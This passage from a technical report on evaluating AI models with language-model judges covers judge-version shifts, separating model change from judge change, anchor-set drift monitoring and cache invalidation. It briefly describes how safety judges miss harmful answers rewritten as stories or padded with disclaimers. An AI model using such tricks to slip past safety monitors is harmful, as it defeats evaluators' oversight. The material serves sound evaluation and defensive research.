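| Zhang and Yang | GPT yes, Gemma perhaps; Qwen and DeepSeek more lenient | Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek separated sound from flawed work better; GPT slightly worse; Mistral much worse |
| Guo | Claude Opus and Gemini much stricter | Not known until ICLR announces its decisions |
| Sunkavalli | Three of five replacements stricter, two more lenient | Agreement with human scores rose twice, fell twice and was unclear once |
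| Yang and colleagues | Not measured | One upgrade of six clearly better, on two datasets |

Guo found the largest shifts. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers on the accept side, and Opus 5.5 rated 10% of them there. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. About 24% of all initial human reviews at the conference were on the accept side, so by that standard the old versions were too generous and the new ones somewhat too harsh.

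Telling the judges that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't remove the difference. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The two versions still ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers. When Guo accepted each version's own top 30% instead of using a fixed rating cutoff, agreement rose from 32 to about 46 of 56 papers, so a large part of the Opus change was a shift in the rating scale.

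The newer versions also wrote different critiques. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the critiques and had both versions rate both sets. Averaged over the two rating versions, replacing the old critiques with the new ones lowered acceptance by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. An evaluator who has a new judge score the old judge's stored explanations, without letting it examine the original text and write its own, may therefore get a different verdict from the one the new judge would have reached.

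Sunkavalli's results show that a newer judge can be better by one measure and worse by another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered essays about as well as Sonnet 4.5 but scored them 133 points lower on average. Its correlation with the human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, but its agreement with them fell. Eleven of the 12 judges were already stricter than the human graders, so a more lenient version usually agreed with the graders more.

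Calibration on 100 essays with human scores almost exactly cancelled the false 133-point decline in the average, but it reduced the typical error on a single essay, averaged over the judges, only from 191 points to about 160. Sunkavalli also lost access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through the study. Evaluators who want verdicts from both the old and new judges on the same texts should collect them before the old judge becomes unavailable.

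The upgrade that clearly helped in Yang and colleagues' study was from Qwen3-1.7B to the larger Qwen3-4B, which raised accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, from 46.3% to 61.7%. Across successive MiniMax releases, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points. Those releases may still give different verdicts, because two judges with equal accuracy can be wrong about different items.

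The studies disagree on direction, so an evaluator can't assume that a newer judge will be stricter. Guo's judges are mostly recent leading models reading research papers, and GPT-5.5 also became stricter on research proposals, so there may be a trend for that kind of text. Sunkavalli's essays show no such trend, even within one model family, where Sonnet became more lenient with one update and stricter with the next. All four studies show that the release date is a poor guide to whether old and new verdicts can be combined.

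### The same safety answers under different judges

Most of this evidence comes from research papers, essays and general chat. Several safety studies have also scored identical answers with different judges, and the effect of switching judges ranged from almost none to very large.

The most reassuring case is *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems for robots recognise and respond to risks. It reports the scores that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each gave to the same stored responses from five models. Replacing GPT-5 with either of the other judges changed no score by more than 1.5 percentage points. The judges had reference answers and a criterion for each part of the response, which left little room for interpretation.

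At the other extreme, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares three open-weight judges on about 280,000 responses from 15 benchmarks, including some ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests. All three judges gave the same label only about 22% of the time. Three judges choosing between two labels by coin flip would all agree 25% of the time, though this comparison is rough because some benchmarks may use more than two labels. The judges ranged from 4 to 27 billion parameters, so some of the disagreement is probably due to the weakness of the smallest ones.

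The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts that defined harm the same way but differed in structure and wording. With each prompt, Claude judged the same answers from six models to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

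Most of that range came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the harmful share moved by 39.6 percentage points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. Cybercrime, the category closest to the bank email, moved by 3.5 points. Zhang also compared three judge models, which agreed with each other less than one model did across different prompts. But each model used different prompts, so the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement came from the models themselves. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* found a similar dependence on subject.

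According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence.

A comparison can hold under a new judge even when the measured rates change. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared two forms of the same prompts using verdicts from GPT-5 nano, and later re-scored all the stored responses with GPT-5 mini. The difference between the forms had the same direction and was statistically significant under both judges. The paper warns readers not to compare its failure rates with those from papers that used another judge.

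### How well safety judges agree with people

Disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is right. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority label of three people on 596 answers to harmful requests. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that match the human label. Recall is the share of the answers people labeled harmful that the judge also calls harmful. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

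| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of answers labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Replacing the classifier with Qwen2.5-7B would lower the measured failure rate from 53% to 8% on the same answers. The three language models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so these figures are weak evidence of how a leading model with a careful rubric would judge.

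Gao suggests correcting a reported failure rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This works for the classifier on these 596 answers, but precision depends on how common harmful answers are. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If only 5% of a safer model's answers were harmful, the classifier would report a failure rate of about 20%, and Gao's correction would lower that only to 17%.

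Stronger judges do better, agreeing with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator labelled 185 responses for unsafe compliance, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between judges and people on whether a final answer was unsafe. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 0.76 between pairs of human annotators, with its judge within 0.05 of that. The samples are small, though, and with the 80 examples in *Chain of Risk*, the margin of error on kappa is roughly ±0.15.

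Two judges' verdicts aren't necessarily interchangeable, even if both judges agree well with people. If each judge matches the human label on 90% of answers and their mistakes are independent, the judges will disagree with each other on 18% of answers.

### Applying the version studies to safety verdicts

None of these safety studies compares successive versions of one language-model judge on the same answers. The closest comparison is between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, which differ in size. The Perspective API shows that a new version of a safety classifier can change many verdicts, and Guo's results show how far a language model's pass mark can move, but the effect of a typical upgrade on safety verdicts is still unknown. It is probably smaller when the judge checks an answer against a detailed reference, as in *EmbodiSafety*, and larger when the judge has to weigh several qualities at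 once, as a paper reviewer does. Deciding whether an agent's long transcript shows deception is more like reviewing a paper.

The three kinds of change also apply to yes-or-no verdicts, but the failure rate alone doesn't show which one occurred. Suppose the old judge labelled 400 of 5,000 generations "complied" and the new one labels 500. If the 500 include all of the old judge's 400, the new judge has probably just become stricter. If the 500 include only 300 of those 400, the judges disagree on 300 generations and differ in what they count as compliance. The evaluator can tell these cases apart only by comparing the verdicts one by one, which requires the old verdicts as well as the generations.

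Calibration can do less with labels than with scores. Even if the new judge is simply stricter, 4,600 generations have the same old label, "refused", so the evaluator can't tell from it which 100 of them the new judge would fail. The evaluator can adjust the overall rate but has to re-score the generations to correct individual verdicts.

Zhang and Yang's first threshold also needs replacing. They reject a judge that gives more than half of all items the same score, but a good safety judge would label 92% of answers "refused" if the model's failure rate were 8%. A better test is to give the new judge 100 answers that people have labelled harmful and 100 labelled harmless. A judge that labels 90 of the first group and 10 of the second "complied" can tell them apart, but one that labels 12 and 10 can't, even though the failure rate it reports on a real evaluation might look normal.

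## Telling a change in the model from a change in the judge

When the target model and the judge have both changed since the last evaluation, either change could cause a higher failure rate. An evaluator who kept the old model's answers can separate the two effects by having the old and new judges each score both sets of answers.

### Scoring both sets of answers with both judges

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 answers from the old version of a model and 5,000 from the new version. The two judges report these failure rates:

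| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 4% | 7% |
| New answers | 5% | 8% |

The failure rate doubles from 4% to 8% between the original result and the latest one. Switching judges adds three points on either set of answers, and switching answers adds one point under either judge. So three of the four points come from the judge and one from the model.

The judge's share is the more precise estimate because both judges read the same texts, as in the earlier comparison of two rubrics. If the new judge only adds failures, the standard error is about 0.24 points for the judge's share and 0.41 for the model's. With 1,000 answers from each version, the model's share would have a standard error of 0.93 points, and the evaluator couldn't tell the model's change from chance.

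School testing programs have used old answers in this way for years. In NAEP, a national assessment of US pupils, current scorers score a pool of answers from an earlier assessment, and their scores are compared with the original ones. For questions worth two or three points, NCES, the agency responsible for NAEP, wants agreement between the years to be within 8 percentage points of the agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. An evaluator can set a similar standard for a judge by first measuring how much its verdicts vary when it is re-run on the same outputs.

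Re-scoring only some of the old answers saves money but can mislead. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that the usual agreement and significance statistics can be very inaccurate, depending on how researchers choose the answers to re-score. In the example above, the old judge failed 200 of the 5,000 old answers. Suppose the evaluator re-scores 100 of those failures and 100 of the 4,800 passes, and the new judge fails all 100 of the failures and three of the passes. The failure rate in this sample rises only from 50% to 51.5%. Weighting each group by its real size gives 200 + 144 = 344 failures, or 6.9%, close to the true 7%. That estimate depends heavily on three answers, so the evaluator should re-score many more of the passes.

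### When the two effects interact

The separate effects don't always add up to the total change. Suppose the new judge fails 10% of the new answers instead of 8%. Switching judges now adds three points to the failure rate on the old answers and five on the new ones, while switching answers adds one point under the old judge and three under the new one. Of the six-point total rise, one point for the model and three for the judge account for only four. The other two appear only when the new judge scores the new answers.

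Averaging the estimates attributes two points to the model and four to the judge, but it doesn't explain the interaction. The new model may write more answers that the judges score differently, such as a fraud warning followed by a usable phishing email. People can label the answers on which the judges disagree. If the labels support the new judge on both sets of answers, the model's failure rate rose by three points, and the old judge missed most of the rise.

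Interactions between model and judge are likely in safety evaluations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against human labels and found that the judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the answer and which attack produced it. People labelled only answers that another judge had called harmful, so the low accuracies it reports don't describe ordinary use. Style alone can also affect judges. When *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite answers as stories, the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed rose by 24 percentage points. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), adding an apology to an answer shifted the preferences of five of 11 judges by more than 10%.

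### What is lost with the old judge or the old answers

The full comparison requires the old judge and the text of the old answers. If either is missing, the evaluator cannot fill one cell of the two-by-two table.

| What is missing | Failure rates the evaluator can get | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 4%, 7%, 8% | Judge's effect on old answers; model's effect under the new judge |
| Old answers (only verdicts stored) | 4%, 5%, 8% | Model's effect under the old judge; judge's effect on new answers |
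| Both | 4%, 8% | Only the total change |

Three cells are enough if the effects simply add up, but an evaluator can't tell from three cells whether they do. With the interaction, an evaluator without the old judge would get 4%, 7% and 10% and attribute three points of the increase to the model. An evaluator without the old answers would get 4%, 5% and 10% and attribute one point to it. If the old model is still available, the evaluator can replace missing answers by generating new ones, but a retired hosted judge usually can't be recovered.

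Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a company that uses an AI agent to interview job applicants and has people score recordings of the interviews. Between 9 May and 10 August 2026, the average score rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. But a second reviewer had joined on 21 May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. Because both reviewers had scored the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could adjust for which reviewer gave each score, and they found that the agent had improved by 0.48 standard deviations.

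The second reviewer gave much lower marks for slow responses but flagged fewer critical failures, so no single correction would have worked for every measure. The gap between the reviewers also ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches. Zhang and Esposito recommend having two raters score part of every batch, and they apply the same advice to language-model judges, since "a judge version is a rater". But this overlap can't reveal a change that all the raters share. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the agent would have appeared to improve.

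### Why an unchanged judge can still mislead

Evaluators can keep the judge from changing along with the model by fixing an open-weight judge and having it score every set of answers. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) uses a fixed model to study whether human reviewers' preferences have changed. It argues that even an inaccurate fixed rater can separate a change in the reviewers from a change in the papers, if its errors are consistent from year to year.

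That condition often fails when the target model changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) tested it on coding agents, where running the software's tests shows whether a patch works. Three fixed judges each compared 20 pairs of agent versions. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's error rates differed detectably between the two versions. The judges also accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. In a separate test on customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a habit that the reference score ignored.

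Suppose two versions of a model each give harmful answers to 7% of prompts, but the new version adds more disclaimers. The judge catches 80% of the old version's harmful answers and only 60% of the new version's, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers from each. It then reports failure rates of 6.5% and 5.1%. The new version appears 1.4 percentage points safer, although neither the true failure rate nor the judge has changed.

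Correcting both results with the judge's error rates on the old version increases the false improvement. The correction subtracts the rate of false flags, then divides by the rate of correct flags minus the rate of false flags (0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79). This gives the right answer for the old version, 7%, but 5.2% for the new one, a false improvement of 1.8 points. In Jiapeng Li's coding data, reusing the old version's correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points, though some of the increase is probably sampling noise that the division magnifies. In simulations, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that applying one correction to two models was worse than applying none when the judge's accuracy differed enough between them. A separate correction for each model removes this bias but can be very noisy.

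A judge can also become less accurate because the mix of cases has changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, repeatedly revised a judge's prompt using human scores of customer-service chats. In one set of tests, a revised rubric's typical error was 58% below the original prompt's. After the researchers changed the mix of low-scoring and high-scoring chats, the same rubric's error was 12% above the original's. They call this "judge drift", although neither the judge nor its prompt changed. Only fresh human labels on current answers can reveal this loss of accuracy.

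### Checking the judge continuously

The two-by-two comparison works well when the evaluator knows that something has changed. But a hosted judge can change without notice, and an evaluator who monitors a product every day needs to know whether a drop in scores comes from the product or the judge. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) uses an *anchor set* for this, which is a fixed set of human-labeled answers that the current judge scores repeatedly. The target model never regenerates these answers, so a change in it can't affect their scores.

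For each anchor, the software calculates the gap between the judge's score and the human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means they agree. The baseline is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors, so a judge that is always slightly lenient causes no alarm, because the baseline includes its leniency.

The software then bets that the gap has changed, much as the gambler in Richter and colleagues' test bets on a change in the target model. It starts with a stake of 1. When a high score means a good answer, the stake that bets on a harsher judge changes as follows:

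new stake = old stake × (1 + bet × (baseline − gap))

For a more lenient judge, the last bracket is (gap − baseline). The software sets the size of each bet from earlier gaps, before it sees the next score, and limits it so that the stake can't become negative. With a baseline of 0.5 and a bet of 1 each time, five anchors might give these results:

| Judge's score | Human label | Gap | Multiplier | Stake |
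|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.38 |

If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that a stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often someone checks it. This property is called *anytime validity*. Yitao Li's main test uses ten stakes, one for each direction of the five scores per answer. If it raises an alarm when any stake reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. A safety evaluation with a single yes-or-no verdict would need only two stakes, and could raise the alarm at 20 with the same 10% limit.

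A second set of bets watches the scores of the product's new answers. A cheap judge scores all of them and the main judge scores a sample, and an alarm means that quality seems to have fallen. The software combines the two kinds of alarm using a *guard window*, a waiting period measured in new answers:

- "None": neither alarm has sounded.
- "Judge": the anchor alarm sounded before the quality alarm, or no later than the end of the guard window after it.
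- "System": the quality alarm sounded, and the guard window ended without an anchor alarm.

The waiting period is needed because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers, which can set off the quality alarm before the anchor alarm. If the quality alarm sounds at answer 700 and the anchor alarm at answer 900, a 300-answer window gives the verdict "judge". A 50-answer window would have ended at answer 750 with the verdict "system", and the company might have withdrawn a good model.

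### How well the monitor worked

Yitao Li simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers with a change after the 300th, and ran each test 60 times. The main setup had 200 anchors, and the judge re-scored one of them for every five new answers. When the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the monitor identified a judge change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. On a dataset of text summaries, it did so in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it identified the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

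In these runs, the judge's change was never mistaken for a change in the product, but the test was easy because the quality alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge mostly raises them. Yitao Li therefore also tested the same judge with a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. In half of the 120 runs, the product also got worse. The table shows how many runs ended in the verdict "judge"; the rest ended in "system".

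| Guard window | Only the judge changed | Judge and product both changed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 50 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| 150 answers | 52 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 300 answers | 57 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

The headline result, 110 correct attributions out of 120, comes from the last row. In 53 of those 110 runs, the product had also got worse, but the verdict did not show this. Yitao Li counts these 53 runs as correct because a changed judge makes the quality alarm unreliable. A safety evaluator would still need to investigate the real decline in those runs.

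Using too few anchors can be worse than missing an alarm, because a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the system. In a test with a large artificial shift in the judge's scores, the smaller anchor set, which was re-scored less often, led to the wrong verdict of "system" in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. This happened because the quality alarm went off long before the anchors could provide enough evidence. With 200 anchors and frequent re-scoring, this error never occurred on the chatbot data.

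For comparison, Yitao Li applied a standard z-test at the 5% level to recent anchor gaps and repeated it after every new score. The z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. A more careful traditional method kept false alarms to 8%, but it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs.

All these runs reused one stored set of scores from each judge, so a judge always gave an anchor the same score until the simulated change. Real judges' scores vary between calls. A baseline calculated from a single score per anchor will therefore be slightly off, and if a betting method runs long enough, that error can trigger a false alarm. Scoring each anchor several times before monitoring starts reduces the error.

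### Can only the judge move the anchors?

Yitao Li's method assumes that only a change in the judge can change the anchor scores. This is true if "the judge" includes everything that produces a verdict: the model, its prompt and settings, the code that reads its reply, and any filter the provider applies. The filter matters especially for safety anchors because they contain harmful text. Even with ordinary chatbot answers, the provider's content filter blocked the strictly prompted judge on three items. If a provider starts blocking a judge from reading phishing emails, the anchor alarm may go off even though the model behind the judge hasn't changed.

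An anchor alarm can also go off when the judge hasn't become worse. If the evaluator corrects the rubric's line on fraud warnings, as in the earlier example, the judge may disagree with the old human labels on the answers that line covers. The evaluator then has to relabel those answers and calculate a new baseline.

A more serious problem is that the judge can change without moving the average anchor gap. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correctness score fell by only 0.008, yet 30% of individual scores changed, because the rises and falls almost cancelled out. With yes-or-no safety verdicts, the average stays the same if the judge starts to miss 30 more harmful anchors and flag 30 more harmless ones. Separate bets for harmful and harmless anchors would detect both changes. A change confined to one topic can also disappear in the average. Separate bets for each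 topic could detect it, but they need more anchors.

Anchors can miss a change in the judge if they don't resemble the target model's current answers. An anchor set made from GPT-4o's answers would consist largely of stock refusals, which GPT-5 hardly ever writes. A new judge might score those refusals as the old one did but score partly helpful answers much more harshly. The anchor scores would then stay the same, and the monitor would wrongly attribute the change to the target model. Jiapeng Li points out that anchors test the judge's stability, not its validity on the outputs under comparison, so they can't show whether even an unchanged judge scores a new model's answers accurately. The evaluator can add labelled answers from each new version of the target model while keeping the old anchors for continuity. The same applies to the set that Zhang and Yang use to decide whether to reject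 a new judge, re-score with it or calibrate it. They say this set must come from the same kind of task as the evaluation.

Both of Yitao Li's anchor sets come from public datasets, which a developer could include in a judge's training data. Suppose the old judge missed ten harmful anchors and wrongly flagged ten harmless ones, for an average gap of 0.5. A new judge that has memorised the human labels makes no mistakes on the anchors, and its average gap is also 0.5, so the alarm isn't triggered even if the new judge is much stricter on answers it hasn't seen. Private anchors reduce this risk, but a hosted judge's provider still receives their text every time the judge scores them. Yitao Li didn't test for this.

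Anchor calls have to bypass every cache, including any at a gateway or provider. The evaluator repeatedly sends the same anchor texts to the same judge, so an ordinary cache keeps returning the old verdicts even after the provider moves the judge's alias to a new version, and the anchor gap stays the same. The target model's new answers aren't in the cache, so the new judge scores those. If it is harsher, the quality alarm goes off with no change in the anchor gap, and the monitor reports "system", mistaking a change in the judge for a decline in the model. A successful test with a stricter rubric doesn't prove that the monitor can detect a new judge model, because the rubric's text is part of the cache key and changing it produces new verdicts.

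When the judge and the target model change at about the same time, the rule returns "judge" by design. A false anchor alarm can also hide a later decline in the model, because the rule gives priority to an earlier anchor alarm. After a "judge" verdict, the evaluator can have one judge score stored answers from before and after the suspected date of the change. If the old judge is still available, scoring both sets with both judges shows how much each change contributed. With only the new judge, the evaluator can still measure the difference between the two sets, but needs human labels for answers from both to tell whether the model's true failure rate has changed.

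## When to keep, re-check or discard stored results

Evaluators shouldn't delete a cache entry just because the target model has changed, since they need old answers to separate changes in the model from changes in the judge. *Invalidation* means marking an entry as unusable for a particular purpose. A refusal from 2 November may be invalid as evidence of how the model behaves in December but still be useful for testing a rubric.

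### Age, known events and failed tests

| Reason to invalidate | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The entry is more than seven days old | The model may have changed on the first day, or not at all |
| Known event | The provider moves an alias, or the evaluator edits the rubric | Some changes are never announced |
| Failed test | New answers differ from stored ones more than re-runs normally do | A test can miss small changes and anything that happens after it |

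A known event is the best of these reasons because it usually shows which entries to distrust. Evaluators know about their own edits, but they can't count on hearing about a provider's. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 publicly documented failures of deployed systems and found that 53% were silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This is a reason not to rely on announcements alone, but it isn't an estimate of how many model updates go unannounced, because the incidents cover many kinds of failure and some of the paper's categories count as silent by definition.

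Some events invalidate only the entries from a certain period. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem gave evaluators reason to distrust answers stored during the August and September faults, but answers from July might have represented the repaired service quite well. An evaluator who deleted the July answers when the faults began would have lost the better data.

A sensible policy uses all three reasons. The evaluator acts on known events at once, tests for unannounced changes between them, and sets an age limit on stored results in case the first two steps miss a change.

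### Inspect's one-week default

Inspect's default expiry of one week limits the damage from an unnoticed change. If the provider replaces the model on Tuesday, an answer stored on Monday can stay in use only until the following Monday.

The same one-week expiry applies to every model, though. It is too short for open weights on the evaluator's own machine, which change only when the evaluator changes them. For a hosted model it may be too long. If a provider changes a model once every 60 days on average, as in the earlier example, the chance of a change within seven days is 1 − e^(−7/60), or about 11%. Himmelreich's trolley-problem results shifted between 5 and 14 March, so a one-week cache could have returned outdated answers for most of that time. A shorter expiry lowers the risk but cannot remove it, because the provider can change the model while the evaluation is running.

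A fixed expiry can also cause scheduled evaluations to reuse old answers. If stored answers expire after a week and an evaluator runs the same test every Monday at nine, a run that starts an hour early returns last week's answers, while one that starts an hour late produces new ones. Daily runs can produce seven logs with different dates from one set of answers. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali, 2026) describes this problem in a cache for speed tests of AI serving software at MasterControl, a company that serves regulated industries. A repeated test returns the stored numbers, so each setup has only one real measurement. In one comparison, a newer graphics processor was slower than the older one, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the result was real.

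Expired entries stay on disk until the user removes them with `inspect cache prune`. After a known event, the user can run `inspect cache clear`, which deletes everything or only the entries for named models, according to UK AISI's *inspect cache*. Neither command can delete only the entries from a given period, such as a two-week fault. The user can instead change a scope label, which stops the old entries from matching new requests but keeps them on disk.

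### How far a change spreads

A change invalidates only the stored results that depend on what changed. The table shows this for the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with five generations each, where the generations cost $128 and the verdicts $33.

| What changes | Generations | Verdicts | Failure rate | Cost of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for the average or its margin of error | Keep | Keep | Recalculate | $0 |
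| Code that parses the judge's replies | Keep | Parse the stored replies again | Recalculate | $0 |
| Rubric or judge model | Keep | Replace | Recalculate | $33 |
| Reference answers for 10 prompts | Keep | Replace 50 | Recalculate | $0.33 |
| Wording of 10 prompts | Replace 50 | Replace 50 | Recalculate | $1.61 |
| Target model, its settings or its tools | Replace | Replace | Recalculate | $161 |

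The last row applies only to claims about the present.

Some software already follows most of these rules. LatticeFlow's *Caching* describes how the company's evaluation tool, AI GO!, reuses a whole result if the task, dataset version, models, scorers and metrics all match. If only the scoring has changed, it keeps the model's answers and computes new scores. But it treats a new metric as a change in scoring, so it judges every answer again even if only the way verdicts are averaged has changed. With a language model as judge, this costs money and makes the old and new results harder to compare, because some verdicts will change from one run to the next.

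Discarding only the results that a change affects can preserve a lot of good data. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) tested this on a different kind of cache, in which agents store fixes for errors they have met when calling other software. It proposes stamping each fix with a version, so that an agent can discard the outdated ones and keep the rest. When the researchers instead discarded every fix linked to a changed table, five of the seven models never succeeded on the first try afterwards. Similarly, if an evaluation has 5,000 stored generations and ten corrected prompts produced 50 of them, only those 50 need replacing.

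Rubrics are harder to divide up because a judge reads the whole rubric for every answer. Changing the line about fraud warnings could also affect verdicts on copyright or weapons, so the evaluator should re-score every answer after any edit. The same applies to an unexplained change in a hosted model, since the provider doesn't show which answers the change affects.

### A spot check

When nothing is known to have changed, the evaluator can re-run a random share of the entries before relying on the rest:

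1. Decide in advance how much extra disagreement would matter, and what to do if the check finds it.
2. Choose prompts at random and take one stored answer for each.
3. Send the same requests again, bypassing every cache.
4. Have the same version of the judge score the stored answers and the new ones, so that a change in the judge can't affect the result.
5. Count how often the two verdicts disagree.
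6. Compare this with ordinary re-run variation, measured on a second random group of prompts by comparing two answers collected at about the same time.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Dai, Jia and Bouras (2025) warn in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* that simple reuse of cached responses destroys the statistical independence that such comparisons need. Their design, Mnimi, requires a program to specify, for each reference to a model, whether repeated calls may share an answer or must get separate ones.

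Suppose two answers from the unchanged model get different verdicts on 5% of prompts, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 10%. The number of prompts needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10, and p is their average, 0.075. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The result is about 435 prompts per group. The table shows what happens with smaller groups.

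| Prompts per group | Chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% | Chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 29% |
| 50 | 15% | 62% |
| 100 | 27% | 90% |
| 200 | 48% | Over 99% |
| 435 | 80% | Over 99% |

Re-running only a few prompts can miss a real change. If the disagreement rate doubled from its usual 5% to 10%, an evaluator who re-ran 20 prompts would still have a 39% chance of finding one disagreement or none, which would look normal. Reporting the uncertainty is better than writing "no significant change". With 435 prompts per group and disagreement rates of 5% and 6%, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about −2 to +4 percentage points, so a small change is still possible.

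Stored results can make the check cheaper. If the original run had five epochs, the evaluator can measure ordinary variation by comparing answers across them. Once the evaluator knows this baseline precisely, about 200 new answers are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% with the same power. In the running example, generating them would cost about $5.

For a very safe model, a spot check may save little. If the model has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, two verdicts on the same prompt disagree about 2% of the time. If its failure rate doubles, old and new verdicts disagree about 3% of the time. Detecting that increase takes roughly 3,800 prompts per group, so the evaluator might as well repeat the whole evaluation.

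The disagreement rate can also stay the same after a large change. Suppose the model complies with a harmful request half the time, and the provider then makes it refuse every time. Half of the stored verdicts are "complied", so old and new verdicts disagree in 50% of cases, the same rate as between two answers from the old model. The evaluator therefore also has to check the direction of the changes. Before the update, about as many verdicts would have changed from "refused" to "complied" as the other way, whereas afterwards every change is towards refusal.

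The evaluator can check stored verdicts by rerunning only the judge on a random sample of the old answers. The baseline is then how often the judge's verdicts differ when it judges the same answer more than once.

### Why the sample should be random

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested whether it is wasteful to re-run prompts that always give the same result. The paper studied an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The paper used 574 past runs to compare ways of estimating the full score from part of the benchmark.

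One method reused a question's usual verdict if at least 97% of the past week's results agreed, and ran the other questions. It ran 69% of the benchmark on average, and its estimate was typically 1.54 percentage points from the true score. Running a random 67% of the questions and ignoring the rest was more accurate, with an error of 0.93 points. When the method reused only verdicts that hadn't changed all week, it ran 82% of the questions and still had an error of 0.81 points.

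A likely reason is that the rule replaces rare results with the usual one. This is especially bad for a safety evaluation, where the rare result is often the failure. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time. It has about a 90% chance of refusing in all five of five runs. If 700 of 1,000 prompts are like this and the cache supplies a refusal for all of them, the evaluation misses about 14 failures per run, which lowers the measured failure rate by 1.4 percentage points.

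Reuse largely preserved the order of She and Lin's runs. At the 97% setting, its ranking had a correlation of 0.992 with the true one, compared with 0.983 for the random sample. Similar errors in every run would mostly cancel when the runs are compared. So a developer who wants to know which of ten versions is best can reuse stable verdicts, but one who needs the failure rate shouldn't. She and Lin didn't test how often the methods would miss a regression or change a release decision.

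For their own product, they chose a third method, a fixed set of questions covering the full range of difficulty. They recommend recalibrating it after a material change to the model, prompts, tools or surrounding software, and occasionally running the full benchmark to measure how far the estimate has drifted.

### Replay and refresh modes

MasterControl's tool has an `--only-cache` option that works like the replay mode in Mitra's framework and stops with an error when it finds no match. It lets someone rebuild a report on a computer that can't run the model. Replay is the right mode for comparing rubrics and for checking that a published figure follows from the stored data.

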